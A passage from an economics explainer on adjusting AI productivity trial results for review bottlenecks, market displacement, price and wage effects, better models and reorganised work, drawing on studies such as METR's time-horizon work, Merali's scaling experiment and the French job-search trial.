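The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Quality may still have fallen, because a team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. A flaw that makes the program harder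 to change next year would not appear in these figures.

The study also did not measure releases, sales or customers' use of the product. Applying the GitHub ratios to the 46 percent gain would give 14 to 43 percent more releases, a range too wide to be of much use. The study is good evidence that AI raised the amount of code entering a company's products, but a forecaster should not assume that the doubling also applied to what the company had to sell.

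### How the limit could loosen

AI can take over some of the checking. At the same company, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers who had almost all tried AI for reviewing, found that 79 percent used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 13 to 23 percent let it write review comments on its own. Most therefore still spent their own time on each review.

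Teams can also clear the queue by reviewing less. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Output then looks higher immediately, while any resulting faults and repairs come later.

The weak-link formula holds human effort at the later stages constant, but firms can move people to the slow stage or hire more for it. Suppose that coding and reviewing each take half of the time needed to make a product, that neither can replace the other, and that the same people can do both. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the time per product falls to 0.5 ÷ 2.8 + 0.5 = 0.68 of its original level, and the team can produce 47 percent more, almost twice the 24 percent in the earlier example. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports similar advice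 from Demirer, who suggests smaller teams and more staff, retrained or newly hired, to merge, release and maintain software.

Better code would need less checking. At the company with the target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval than others of the same size. Newer models may already have narrowed that gap. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The study's data on developers end in March 2026, so its 30 percent figure for releases is out of date for current tools and probably too low. Firms may also gain more as they reorganise their work over several years, but neither better code nor reorganisation would give people more time to try new apps.

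### Choosing a figure outside software

No other industry has comparable measurements of every stage, but books come closest. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. An author can publish there without an editor's approval, so faster writing leads directly to more titles. A hospital or a law firm has many more checks between a draft and a finished service. Most office work also involves other people. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users spent less time searching and writing but mostly saw no change in how much they collaborated.

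The factor used to convert time saved into finished output should depend first on what the trial counted. It can be about 1 for the customer-support study, which counted resolved issues, but should be lower for a trial that timed people writing a single document.

The right pass-through factor also depends on whether the forecast later weights the gain by task. If drafting takes 30 percent of the hours behind a report and a tool cuts drafting time by 40 percent, total hours fall by only 12 percent. A forecast that multiplies the gain by drafting's share of work already accounts for this, so its pass-through factor should cover only the further loss from saved hours that produce nothing and from work that is held up. The GitHub ratios reflect both this further loss and the fact that coding is only part of a developer's job. They therefore suit a forecast that applies the gain to everything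 developers do, but are too low for one that applies it only to their coding.

The two-stage example gives a rough idea of the further loss. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, making one task 26 percent faster raises output by 10.1 percent, which is 0.88 times the 11.5 percent gain if workers could move freely between the stages. If the task becomes 2.8 times as fast, output rises by 24 percent instead of 47 percent, and the factor falls to 0.51. Leisure and AI-related chores reduce the factor further. For an office task where AI saves 10 to 30 percent of the time, a factor of 0.5 to 0.9 seems sensible, but this is a judgement based on a model fitted to software.

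The factor can fall outside the range. It can exceed 1 if the tool also improves the work so that later stages go faster, or if people move to more valuable tasks. It can be close to 0 if the next stage is already full, which a forecaster can often find out by asking how long finished drafts waited for approval before the tool arrived. If they waited for weeks, faster drafting will lengthen the queue until the firm adds approvers.

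## Accounting for competitors, prices and wages

When a firm uses AI to produce and sell more, some of its new customers may have left a competitor, in which case the economy gains less than the firm does. Prices and wages may also change once thousands of firms use the same tool, but a trial with a few hundred people is too small to change them. Economists call these changes general equilibrium effects. They can make the economy-wide gain smaller or larger than a trial result, and few trials can measure them.

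### How the comparison goes wrong

The gap a trial measures equals the gain from giving everyone the tool only if the tool doesn't affect the people without it.

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to half its sales staff, who share a pool of customers with the other half. Each person with the assistant makes 6 more sales a month, but 4 of those would otherwise have gone to colleagues without it. Those colleagues therefore make 4 fewer sales each, and the trial shows a gap of 10 sales per person, although the company has gained only 2 for each person with the assistant. The gap includes the 4 diverted sales twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

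If the 4 sales had come from another company, the colleagues would have lost nothing and the trial would have shown a gain of 6. That is correct for the company but leaves out the other company's loss. A trial can also understate the gain. If people with the assistant make 6 more sales and teach their colleagues enough to make 4 more, the trial shows a gap of only 2, although total sales rose by 10.

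The correction is

market factor = gain per person when everyone has the tool ÷ gap measured in the trial

If everyone has the assistant, no one can take sales from people without it, so only the 2 new sales per person remain. The factor is the gain when everyone has the tool divided by the gain measured in the trial. It is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 when the people who lose sales are in the trial and 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 when they are outside it. In the example with teaching, it is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Measuring the factor requires some markets where nobody has the tool, and hardly any AI trial has included such markets.

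### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that included competitors. It studied a French programme for young people with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each person a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. Three quarters of an agency's fee depended on the person finding a job with a contract of at least six months and keeping it that long.

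The researchers first randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). They then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. Nearly 30,000 people took part, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes. The table shows the results after eight months for those who had no job at the start.

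| | Chance of having a long-term job |
|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same area | +2.5 points |
| Not offered help, compared with areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +0.4 points |

An ordinary trial would have measured the 2.5. Most of that gap existed because the programme made outcomes worse for people without an offer. On these figures, the market factor is 0.4 ÷ 2.5, or 0.16.

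Even the 0.4 leaves out the people who lost. In an area where half the job seekers got an offer, the average change was

(0.5 × 0.4) − (0.5 × 2.1) = −0.85 points

The estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme destroyed jobs. Crépon and colleagues conclude that it created a negligible number of jobs for its cost. The advantage of those offered the programme had disappeared after twelve months.

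This happened because employers did not create enough new vacancies when some applicants searched harder, so applicants competed for much the same jobs. Displacement was worse in the most competitive job markets, where people who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in areas without it. The losses also tended to be larger in occupations where most applicants were graduates like those in the programme.

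The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it came from men, with no clear effect among women. The loss also did not grow steadily with the share of people who got an offer, as the theory predicts it should. That test was weak, though, because eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers. Raising the share of eligible graduates with an offer from 25 to 75 percent therefore raised the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 points.

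Crépon and colleagues also cite studies with conflicting results. Researchers found no significant displacement from a British programme for young unemployed people and little in an online job marketplace, but a Danish study found suggestive evidence of substantial displacement. The 0.16 estimate is therefore a poor guide to other settings. The trial is better evidence that displacement occurs when people compete for a nearly fixed number of jobs or other rewards. An AI tool that polishes job applications would probably help its first users in the same way and do little for total employment.

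### When everyone acquires the same advantage

An advantage can lose value as more people acquire it, even if nobody takes anyone else's job. Heckman, Lochner and Taber examined this with American college tuition in the late 1990s, in *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects*. Researchers usually estimated the effect of a tuition subsidy by comparing young people in places with different fees, and found that more of them went to college where fees were lower.

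A national college subsidy would produce many more graduates, which would reduce the extra pay that a degree brings and make college less attractive. Taxpayers would also have to fund it. Heckman and colleagues point out that the usual comparison leaves out both effects. When they included them in a model of the whole economy, the subsidy drew some people into college but pushed others out, and its effect on enrolment was about a tenth of the size found in earlier studies.

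This result comes from a model rather than an experiment, and it depends on how far graduate pay falls as graduates become more common. Gaurav Khanna found evidence of such a fall in India, where a large expansion of schooling increased the number of educated workers and so lowered the return to education. A forecast of new pupils' future earnings based on the pay gap before the expansion would have been too high.

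A forecast of output needs to treat the two cases differently. A student whom the subsidy fails to attract gains no extra skill, so the economy loses the output that skill would have added. When graduates' pay falls because there are more of them, employers get the same skilled work for less, and they and their customers gain part of what the graduates lose. A fall in workers' earnings from a skill is therefore a poor measure of how much less they produce.

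AI could have the same effect on pay. The first translator to use a good tool can finish twice as many pages at the old price. Once every translator has the tool, the price per page will probably fall, but the extra pages will still be translated. A forecast of translators' incomes based on the first translator's results therefore needs a large reduction that a forecast of pages translated does not.

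### When people outside the programme gain

Other programmes have helped people who were not in them. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that large cash grants to poor households in rural Kenya also benefited households that did not receive one. Recipients spent much of the money at local businesses, whose owners and workers then had more to spend. Comparing recipients with their neighbours would have understated the benefit, because the neighbours were also better off.

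Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found something similar in India's public-works programme, which offers paid work to rural households. When the authorities ran the programme better, poor households' incomes rose. Most of the increase came through the wider labour market, so counting only the programme's payments would have missed it. If public works become a better alternative, private employers have to pay more to attract workers.

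Suppose households in a programme gain $100 a month and their neighbours gain $40. A local comparison gives an estimate of $60, which must be multiplied by 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, to recover the participants' gain. The neighbours' $40 gain is additional and is not included in that factor.

Neither the Kenyan nor the Indian result justifies raising an AI forecast by a similar amount. The Kenyan grants brought money into the villages from outside, whereas a country's firms pay for AI with money they could have spent on something else. In India, part of the workers' gain came at employers' expense, so not all of the rise in poor households' income was a rise in output. AI is more likely to help people outside the adopting firm by making something they use in their own work cheaper or better. For example, if an accounting firm passes on its savings, a bakery pays less for its tax return and can put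 the difference toward an oven.

### Seven experiments at an online retailer

The best AI evidence for thinking about competitors comes from a large cross-border online retailer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments there from September 2023 to June 2024. In each, the company added generative AI to one part of its business and changed nothing else, including prices. Detailed sales data exist for five of the experiments.

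| Use of AI | Change in sales |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | +1.6%, not significant |
| Rewriting titles of Google advertisements | −4.5%, not significant |

The chatbot's gain was large partly because shoppers without it got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Compared with human agents, the chatbot's gain was 3.7 percent and not statistically significant. When a chatbot passed difficult questions to people, sales were 11.5 percent higher than with human agents alone, though that estimate is only marginally significant. A forecast for shops that already answer customers' questions should start from one of these lower figures.

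Nearly all the extra sales came from more people buying something; the average purchase did not grow. The gains were larger among people who had bought little from the site before. These customers may have been new to online shopping or regular customers of another site. It is impossible to tell which from one retailer's sales records, and the two possibilities would have opposite implications for the economy.

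Fang and colleagues checked whether the tools only shifted purchases from one part of the site to another. For example, they found no significant fall in what people in the search experiment bought without searching. They could not observe purchases from competitors, or purchases that shoppers had brought forward from a later month. They also estimated that buyers with access to the tools made up less than 3 percent of the site's active shoppers during each experiment, so competitors had little reason to respond by cutting prices or adding chatbots.

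Three of the researchers had ties to the retailer, one as an employee and two as consultants. The researchers acknowledge these limits and suggest that competitors' responses could either shrink or enlarge the gains. If AI makes online shopping easier everywhere, people may buy more online.

### If half the extra sales came from rivals

Suppose the retailer sells $1,000,000 of goods a month to shoppers who ask questions before buying. The chatbot raises this by 16.3 percent, or $163,000. If half of the extra sales came from rivals, the market as a whole has grown by

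$163,000 × 0.5 = $81,500

which is 8.15 percent of the retailer's original sales. The market factor is 0.5.

If every rival adds an equally good chatbot, each retailer loses as many customers to the others as it wins from them. Every retailer's sales still rise by 8.15 percent if the other half of the effect was new demand. The first retailer is better off than before AI, but its gain is half what it measured in its experiment.

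The half is an assumption, and no study has measured the real share. The market factor also depends on whom the study compares. The shoppers without the chatbot were not competing with those who had it, so the 16.3 percent was right for the retailer. If the study had instead compared this retailer with a rival of the same size that lost the $81,500, the gap would have been $244,500, or 24.45 percent, and the market factor would have been a third instead of a half.

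The remaining $81,500 is not all extra output either. Shoppers who spend more online may spend less on restaurants or save less for next month. National accounts also measure a shop's output by its margin, the difference between what it charges for goods and what it paid for them. With a margin of 30 percent, the $81,500 contains $24,450 of retail output. The other $57,050 covers the cost of the goods. Making them takes labour and materials that may have come from other uses.

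The same caution applies to Fang and colleagues' estimate that the four tools with positive effects are worth about $4.60 to $5.20 a year per consumer. This figure is revenue before costs, and it assumes that the gains from different tools add up and last all year. If half of that revenue came from rivals, the market as a whole would gain $2.30 to $2.60 per consumer.

### AI for every small seller

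*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the market as well as the adopters. It follows sellers on a leading Chinese shopping platform from October 2023 to July 2025. In 2024 the platform built AI into the software sellers already used to run their shops. The AI writes listings, edits product pictures, suggests products and suppliers, and helps with customer service. Sellers get a month free and then pay 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

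Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adopting the system raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent and the number of orders by 47.0 percent. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. Adopters also spent less staff time on each order, which is closer to a productivity gain than higher sales are.

The sellers chose whether to adopt, so the researchers matched each adopter with similar sellers that had not adopted and compared how their sales changed. A second method, which used only the part of adoption explained by an outside factor, confirmed the result. But comparing adopters with competitors on the same platform can count diverted sales twice. Suppose the two groups each start with sales of 100, and adopters take 20.5 from the others. Adopters then have 120.5 and the others have 79.5, which puts adopters 51.6 percent ahead even though total sales have not changed.

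Barwick and colleagues therefore also compared whole product categories. They expected AI to matter most where buyers had struggled to judge products and sellers had struggled to predict demand. In those categories, existing firms sold more, more new sellers entered and more new products appeared. The researchers conclude that AI expanded markets and did not merely move sales from non-adopters to adopters.

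This is the best evidence so far that an AI tool's sales gains can survive wide adoption, and it is a reason not to assume that most of them come from rivals. It doesn't show that the market grew by 51.6 percent, because categories on one platform can also grow by taking sales from shops elsewhere, including other websites, and comparing the categories would not reveal this. For a national forecast, the study supports a market factor for sales above zero, and probably well above it, but doesn't provide a specific value.

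### More books, and better ones for some readers

The book market shows why revenue and output can both be poor measures of what consumers gain. Imas reports that Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new titles tripled while average quality fell, and that they attribute the decline mostly to authors who first published after language models became available. Authors who had published before then continued to produce better work.

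Readers do not choose books at random, so average quality matters less to them than the quality of the books they might pick. Quality rose among the top 1,000 new books each month in a category, but not among the top 100. The benefit therefore seems to come from books that are good but not bestsellers, such as a guide to an unusual hobby that nobody would have written before.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that consumer surplus could eventually rise by 25 to 50 percent because of the larger choice. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they paid. A reader who would have paid $20 for a $12 book has a surplus of $8. If AI leads to another $12 book that suits the reader better and is worth $23 to them, their surplus rises to $11, an increase of 37.5 percent. The publisher's revenue stays the same, and so does recorded output unless statisticians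 adjust for quality.

The 25 to 50 percent is a potential long-run gain to book buyers, and adding it to a GDP forecast would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to treat the tripled number of titles as tripled output, or the surge in new apps as a matching rise in output, since total app use did not rise.

### How prices and wages affect the forecast

Price competition can make a real productivity gain disappear from firms' accounts. Suppose a tool cuts the hours needed to draft a contract by 20 percent, and competition forces every law firm to cut its price by the same percentage. Clients respond by ordering 10 percent more contracts.

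| | Change |
|---|---|
| Contracts | +10% |
| Law firms' revenue (1.10 × 0.80) | −12% |
| Hours worked (1.10 × 0.80) | −12% |
| Contracts per hour (1.10 ÷ 0.88) | +25% |

Labour productivity is up by a quarter, and clients get most of the benefit through lower prices, so a study of revenue would make the tool look harmful to the industry. Law firms also need 12 percent fewer hours. The economy gains the additional contracts even while the lawyers who worked those hours are unemployed, but it gets the full benefit of the higher productivity only if they find equally productive work elsewhere.

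Early adopters' profits are misleadingly high. The first law firm to use an AI tool can charge its old price and keep the savings until other firms catch up. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from its profit about what law firms will earn when all of them have the tool.

Wide use can also make AI more expensive. Carollo and colleagues report that the boom in data centres has already raised the prices of some inputs, such as memory chips. A small pilot uses too little computing to affect its price. If millions of users push that price up, some uses that paid for themselves in a pilot will no longer do so, and other buyers of chips will pay more too. New factories and cheaper models could reverse this, so a forecaster should check the current cost instead of assuming a permanent rise.

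It is too early to estimate from pay data how wages will respond to much wider use of AI. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effects on the American labour market to be small and mixed so far, and the Danish records showed no effect on pay.

### Choosing a market factor

The right factor depends mostly on what the trial measured. If it measured hours saved or work finished in jobs with steady demand, the factor should be near 1, and a range of 0.9 to 1.1 seems sensible. A support agent who resolves a customer's problem faster is not usually taking that problem from another company. Lower prices after everyone adopts the tool would change who benefits but not undo the time saved.

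The factor should be below 1 if the trial measured sales, profits, market share or success in finding a job. For sales, 0.3 to 0.9 is a reasonable range until someone measures how much of the gain comes at rivals' expense. Both ranges are judgements. The factor can be close to 0 for pure contests, such as sellers competing for the single top advertising position on a page, because better titles from every seller don't create more top positions.

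The factor should be above 1 if people without the tool gained from it during the trial, or if the tool lets customers produce more in ways the trial did not count. A drug company that uses AI to find a better treatment may earn only part of what the treatment is worth to patients and their employers. Such benefits are easy to imagine for almost any tool, so a factor much above 1 needs evidence that they exist. The factor also depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. A better treatment might justify a factor of 3 for patients' welfare and 1.1 for GDP.

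Two other parts of a forecast may already include this adjustment. If the pass-through factor already accounts for unsold extra products, the forecaster should not also lower the market factor for weak demand. If the forecaster uses a model of the whole economy in which prices, wages and capital investment respond to AI, the market factor should cover only what the model leaves out, such as sales counted twice in the trial.

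AI companies could measure much of this directly. A platform with sellers in 200 product categories could offer a tool to no sellers in some categories, a quarter in others and all of them in the rest. If sellers without the tool lost sales in categories where others had it, that would reveal displacement. Comparing total sales in the categories where every seller had the tool with those where none did would show how much the market had grown, at least on that platform. The French experiment needed a government's cooperation to vary access across 235 labour markets, but a large platform already controls who gets each new feature.

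## Adjusting for better models and reorganised work

Most of the adjustments so far have lowered the trial result. The best case for raising it is that AI tools, unlike most programmes, keep changing. A tutor in a state-wide rollout teaches much as a tutor in the trial did, but an AI supplier may replace the model tested in a trial several times before a whole workforce has licences. The trial also keeps the same people doing the same jobs in the same order. It therefore misses any gain from better models or redesigned work, either of which could be larger than the gain it measured.

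The evidence on programmers fits this argument. In METR's trials, AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025 but probably sped them up later that year. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The pilot randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6, then less than a year old, or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or 45 percent less time. This was a single task with a clear score, so the saving on ordinary work could be much smaller.

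### Thirteen models in one experiment

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is the broadest test of how much office workers benefit from better models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online, did tasks such as evaluating a supplier's contract or analysing the results of a marketing test. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of thirteen models of different ages and sizes. Each task paid $15, plus another $15 if expert graders scored the work at least 5 out of 7.

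People given any of the models earned 81.3 percent more per minute before bonuses, and their grades were 0.34 standard deviations higher. Workers took about 8 percent less time for each year later that their model was released. The yearly fall was 10.7 percent for analysis and writing tasks. It was 4.8 percent, which could have been due to chance, for tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a chat window, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about current tools that operate other software themselves.

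Part of the 8 percent yearly fall may also come from having a model at all, rather than from having a newer one. Merali assigned people without AI a release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the calculation may include them.

On the analytical tasks, people working with a model averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whichever model they had. People working alone averaged 3.5, and the strongest models working alone scored above 6. Merali concludes that workers improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. If so, employers could raise quality by reassigning tasks, for instance by having the model write the report and a person check only the figures. A trial that gives people a tool without reorganising their work cannot measure that gain.

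### From 8 percent a year to 20 percent in a decade

Merali projects the results forward and arrives at a productivity gain of about 20 percent for the US economy over ten years. The projection starts from workers who are 1.813 times as productive with AI and assumes that task times keep falling by 8 percent a year. It uses year five to represent the decade:

1.813 ÷ 0.92^5 = 2.751, a gain of 175.1 percent

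It then multiplies that gain by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's share of costs:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9 percent

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with AI at the start | 81.3% | Measured, averaged over thirteen models |
| Yearly fall in task time so far | 8% | Measured |
| Yearly fall over the next five years | 8% | Assumed |
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Earlier research |
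| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Acemoglu's 2024 forecast |
| Exposed work that is profitable to do with AI | 100% | Assumed |
| Exposed work actually done with AI | 100% | Assumed |
| Saved time that becomes output | 100% | Assumed |

The multiplication is wrong because Acemoglu's formula calls for the percentage saved on labour costs, which cannot be 175 percent. Work that goes 2.751 times as fast takes 64 percent less time. Exposed labour makes up 11.3 percent of all costs (0.199 × 0.57), so the saving is 7.2 percent of costs, and the same inputs would produce about 7.8 percent more. The gain would be larger if the economy shifted towards the cheaper tasks, but the projection assumes a fixed mix of tasks.

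The assumption about profitability matters even more. Acemoglu expected only about 23 percent of the exposed tasks to be profitable to automate within ten years. Merali drops this limit because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage, but firms also pay to connect the tool to their records, train staff and check the output. Restoring the 23 percent limit reduces the gain from 7.8 to about 1.7 percent.

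The 81.3 percent gain is an increase in the average of each person's earnings per minute, which can rise even when people save no time overall. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task and so earn $0.60 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other 40. They still need 50 minutes between them, but their average earnings rise 56 percent, to $0.94 a minute. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. The average task took about 25 minutes for people without AI and about 26 minutes across all participants. A true gain of 81.3 percent would mean AI users needed 45 percent less time, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

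Other choices make the projection too low. The starting gain averages old models with new ones, and by year ten the projected gain on each task would exceed 300 percent. Merali calls the 19.9 percent a possible lower bound, since AI may also speed up research. But the projection includes none of the discounts for unusual participants, weaker support or lost output. The participants had passed a screening that rejected about 90 percent of applicants, they practised with their model beforehand, and their tasks were short and self-contained. The measured 8 percent a year is useful to a forecaster, but the 20 percent is what that rate would yield if almost everything else went right and the formula were correct.

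### How fast the length of tasks is growing

The models themselves have improved much faster than 8 percent a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it is expected to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the model usually finishes them much sooner.

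METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

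The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was also much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

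### Why longer tasks do not mean as much more output

An eightfold longer horizon does not mean that a firm will produce eight times as much, or even that it will produce more. METR gives several reasons. Its human testers started each task without background knowledge, like new hires, so an employee who knows the project would be faster. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

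The gains also depend on reliability. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which ones. In METR's tests of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed at another third. An employer can gain a lot by handing over the tasks the model always completes, but must check everything if it doesn't know which tasks those are.

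Recent tests on less tidy work show how large the gap can be. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's update also included tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful.

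AI companies have begun to publish time horizons for their own internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is advocating a position, and part of the gap could come from how each company defines a task. But a forecaster who treats METR's horizon as a description of office work could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

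The weak-link limit applies here too. METR (2026) uses a version of the formula for a researcher who splits time between coding and other work, and who can move freed hours to whichever is more useful:

output multiple = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is how many times as fast coding becomes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If coding took 30 percent of the time and the elasticity is 0.5, making coding ten times as fast raises the researcher's output by 58 percent. Infinitely fast coding would raise it by 104 percent. To gain more than that, the researcher needs AI that also helps with the other 70 percent.

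This helps explain how horizons can grow eightfold in a year while Merali's office workers speed up by 8 percent. It also suggests that progress could come in jumps. When a model becomes good enough to take over the slow part of a job, that part no longer limits the speedup, and a forecast that extends a steady trend will miss the jump.

### The productivity J-curve

Before firms can use a new technology well, they have to spend time and money redesigning jobs, retraining staff, cleaning up their data and dropping products that no longer make sense. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this spending distorts productivity statistics, because national accounts count the hours that go into reorganising but mostly leave out what those hours create.

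Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. The firm moves 10 of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. Daily output falls to 90 units with the same paid hours, so measured labour productivity drops by 10 percent. This exaggerates the loss, because the ten are building something valuable. If they return to production the next year and the new methods let each worker make 1.2 units a day, daily output rises to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which exaggerates the improvement, because output per production worker has risen by only 20 percent. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look roughly like a J.

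Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to computers, software and research spending. When they counted the missing investment, they found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

Whether to adjust a forecast up or down therefore depends on the year it covers. A pilot leaves out both the costs and the benefits of reorganising work. Including them could lower the forecast of measured productivity for the next year or two, and an upward adjustment makes sense only for later years.

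### Electric motors in factories

The standard historical example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and a broken belt could stop a whole line.

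Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Many of the first owners to switch replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's station opened.

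Giving a chatbot to someone whose job is otherwise unchanged may be like a careful trial in 1900 that compared a factory powered by a steam engine with the same factory powered by one big electric motor. The trial would have correctly found a small saving in fuel for that factory, but the result would have been almost useless as a forecast for 1925.

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues note in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the main inventions existed by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. AI could be faster because firms already have the computers and internet connections it needs. But most forecasts cover much less than forty or fifty years, so the history of computers supports expecting a small gain within ten years, followed eventually by a large one.

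### Gains through faster research

AI could also raise productivity by helping people invent things. Baily and colleagues call such a technology an "invention in the method of invention", and the microscope is one example. Most inventions raise growth only while people are adopting them, but a better way of doing research keeps adding to growth for as long as the extra discoveries continue.

The effect starts small and accumulates. Suppose discoveries raise an economy's productivity by 1 percent a year, and AI lets researchers make a fifth more of them, so that growth rises to 1.2 percent. After ten years productivity is 2 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and after fifty years it is 10 percent higher. No trial of office workers could detect this effect. It doesn't depend on how much time they save, so a forecaster should add it separately rather than include it in the factor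 for better models.

Baily and colleagues describe how generative AI can sharpen blurred images, fill in missing data, simulate experiments and draft papers. Their evidence that it has raised research output is weaker. The number of AI-related patents in the United States rose by half, but it reached that level in 2019, before ChatGPT, and it reflects research about AI more than research done with AI's help. They also found that after 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research, but these mentions may reflect AI's popularity as much as its actual use.

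Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, where the pace of improvement doubled. METR attributes most of that increase to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out the view that extra research labour is useless without more computing power. A shortage of computing power could still appear later. Other fields may reach their limits sooner. An AI researcher can test an idea on a computer within hours or days, but a new drug needs years of trials in patients, however quickly someone thought of it.

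### The case against a large upward factor

The delays may continue. Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy gain from generative AI, but they doubt that every firm will manage the reorganisation it requires. Earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganise. Baily and colleagues also point out that recent productivity growth already includes the benefits of older software and machine learning. If those benefits are fading, generative AI has to replace them before growth can rise. AI could then raise productivity by 5 percent over a decade without making growth any faster than before.

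Historical examples are also a biased sample. Economists write about electricity and computers because they eventually transformed production. Technologies whose early results were weak and never improved rarely become famous, so the well-known examples cannot show how often a slow start leads to a boom.

The J-curve can also explain almost any result, since a rise in productivity can be taken as the investment paying off and the absence of one as a sign that firms are still investing. To use the idea fairly, a forecaster must say in advance what should happen and when. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2028, firms that redesigned their work around AI in 2026 will produce at least 5 percent more per hour than similar firms that only bought licences. If the gap has not appeared by then, the forecaster should lower the estimate rather than move the date.

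### Dating the tool and raising the estimate

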